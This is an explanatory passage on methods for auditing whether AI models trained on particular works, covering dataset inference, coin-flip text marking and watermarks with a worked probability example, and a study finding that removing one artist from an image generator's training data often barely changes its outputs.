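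Some researchers instead estimate the rate from texts published after the model's training ended. But newer texts differ from older ones in other ways. If a test flags articles from 2021 and clears articles from 2024, it may only be detecting that the model was trained on other texts that mention the names and events of 2021. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in some of their tests, which compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 or later.

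Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the differences between the two sets, but Zhang and colleagues list several drawbacks. The comparison gives no error rate for older works. The developer may have collected a website long before the official cutoff, in which case the texts presumed to be in the training data would not be there. The cutoff date may also be inaccurate, since OpenAI, for example, has said that some training data can be newer.

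Running the test on control texts shows how often one model gives false alarms across those texts, but not how often models that never saw the disputed text would give a false alarm on it. An unusual text might cause a false alarm in half of those models, even if the control texts never do.

### Dataset inference

A single article may leave too weak a trace to detect, but small signs can add up over thousands of articles, so an auditor can test a whole collection at once. *Dataset inference* compares the model's behaviour on a suspected collection with its behaviour on similar texts that were never public, such as an author's unpublished drafts. If the model predicts the published texts much better, its developer probably trained it on them.

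The drafts have to resemble the published texts in every relevant way. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it better without having seen it. Zhang and colleagues also object that, even if the two versions are equally good, publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may train on that writing.

Suppose, for example, that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and that a developer removed every excerpt of the *Harry Potter* books from its training data. The model would still predict a passage about Harry Potter better than the same passage with the name changed to Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry. Dataset inference would wrongly conclude from this difference that the developer had trained on the books.

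A chatbot's ability to summarize a novel is weak evidence that it trained on the novel, because it could have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

Few authors have set aside suitable unpublished texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating them. A neutral party uses a language model to write new texts in the author's style, then adjusts the comparison for differences between real and generated writing. This would also prevent an author from falsely accusing a developer by supplying deliberately mismatched drafts. The method doesn't fully answer the *Harry Potter* objection, since nobody has reviewed or quoted the generated texts.

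### Marking texts at random

An owner can avoid guessing a false-positive rate by making a random choice before publishing a text and later testing whether the model's behaviour matches it. A model that never trained on the text can match the choice only by chance, and the probability of that is known exactly. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) uses the same principle inside a company. The auditor includes each test item in the training data with a probability of 50%, then uses the model to guess which ones were included.

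Suppose a newspaper writes two versions of a sentence in each of 20 articles. For each article, an editor tosses a coin, publishes one version and keeps the other secret. After a developer releases a new model, an auditor checks which version of each sentence the model gives a higher probability. If the model never trained on the published wording or anything derived from it, it has an even chance of favouring the published version each time. The probability that it does so for at least 15 of the 20 is

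$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 2.1\%$$

The probability would be 5.8% for at least 14 and 0.6% for at least 16. A bias in the model toward short sentences or a certain style doesn't matter, because a coin flip determined which version had those features.

The newspaper has to fix its threshold before the test and be able to prove which versions it chose, for example by depositing a sealed list with a notary. The 2.1% figure applies to a single test, so if 50 newspapers test a model that used none of their articles, about one will reach 15 by chance.

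A score below 15 out of 20 doesn't show that the developer excluded the articles. If training on them makes the model favour the published version only 60% of the time, it will reach 15 in just 13% of tests. Using more articles makes the test more sensitive. With 200, a threshold of 115 keeps the false-positive rate at about 2%, and a model with the same weak preference would reach it about 79% of the time.

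Other websites may also quote the chosen sentence, so a positive result would show that the published wording had reached the model, but a developer that had blocked the newspaper's own site could still be telling the truth. The newspaper can reduce this risk by adding a mark that readers never see, such as a random string hidden in the page's code. Zhang and colleagues show that if there are *N* possible strings and the model ranks the real one among its *k* most likely, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. With a random nine-digit number, a rank in the top 1% gives a rate of at most 1%. However, a developer's clean-up software might remove the hidden string before training and leave the article in the data.

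A *watermark* spreads the random choice through the whole text. Software divides the vocabulary at random into two lists and makes words from one of them slightly more common. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to use those words more often too. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect is detectable even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

None of these methods helps with works the owner has already published without a mark. For those, Zhang and colleagues accept the extraction of a long, unpredictable passage as evidence of use, although the model may have learned the passage from another website.

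### When removing an artist changes almost nothing

So far, the difficulty has been detecting the traces that a text leaves in a model. With image generators, a single work may leave almost no trace in a typical output. Dai and Gifford (2026) tested this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* by leaving out one part of the training data at a time and generating the image again from the same starting noise.

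They measured how far each image depended on any one part of the data. If *y* is the original image and $y'_i$ is the image generated without part *i*, the *counterfactual radius* is the largest change that leaving out one part can cause:

$$\text{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,y'_i)$$

A part could be a single picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. A radius near zero means no single part made much difference to the image.

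Retraining a model for every picture or artist would have taken far too long, so Dai and Gifford built generators that average the predictions of several smaller diffusion models. For example, with four small models and six artists, each artist's work can go to a different pair of models. To remove one artist, the researchers switch off that artist's pair. The remaining two models were not trained on that artist's work, but between them they were trained on work by the other five. Twenty small models give enough combinations to do this for 184,756 separate parts of the training data.

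Dai and Gifford trained 24 image generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a generator had trained on, the less its outputs changed when they left a picture, a person or an artist out of the training data. They call this *attribution decay*. In one set of 3,731 generated black-and-white images of digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whatever they left out.

Dai and Gifford divided collections of different sizes into 96 parts, so that they always removed the same share. The changes still shrank as the collection grew, so the effect does not arise only because each picture is a smaller share of a larger collection. The researchers also checked their method by training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, most with one image missing. Those models showed the same trend, but the researchers compared only two small collections, of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits.

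The nearest training image also became a less reliable guide to an output's source. One image from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks most closely matched a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When the researchers left all of Jones's work out of the training data, the generator made nearly the same image, so an auditor would have been wrong to credit Jones on the basis of the match.

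Finding no copies of an artist's work in a model's outputs doesn't show that the developer excluded that work from training. If an output would look almost the same with or without the artist's work in the training data, no one can tell from the output whether the model was trained on it. A developer could train on everything the artist ever painted, falsely claim to have excluded it, and still pass a search for copies.

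The study's largest collection had 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on up to about a billion, so its conclusions about them are an extrapolation, although the trend supports them. Dai and Gifford consider removing only one picture, person or artist at a time, and removing a whole school of painters could have a much larger effect. The results also describe typical outputs, and they acknowledge that large models occasionally produce near-identical copies. An output like the Lotz portrait would presumably change a great deal if every copy of the photograph were missing from the training data.

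Developers may use attribution decay as a legal defence, arguing that an image doesn't infringe a painter's copyright if it would have looked the same without the painter's work in the training data. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai told Yavuz (2026) that a generator might still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* after a developer had removed the original, if parodies and other traces remained in the data. He also found this defence ironic, because "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

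At most, the defence would cover the model's outputs. Hockney could still object that the developer had copied his paintings to train the model, even if the output would have looked the same without them.
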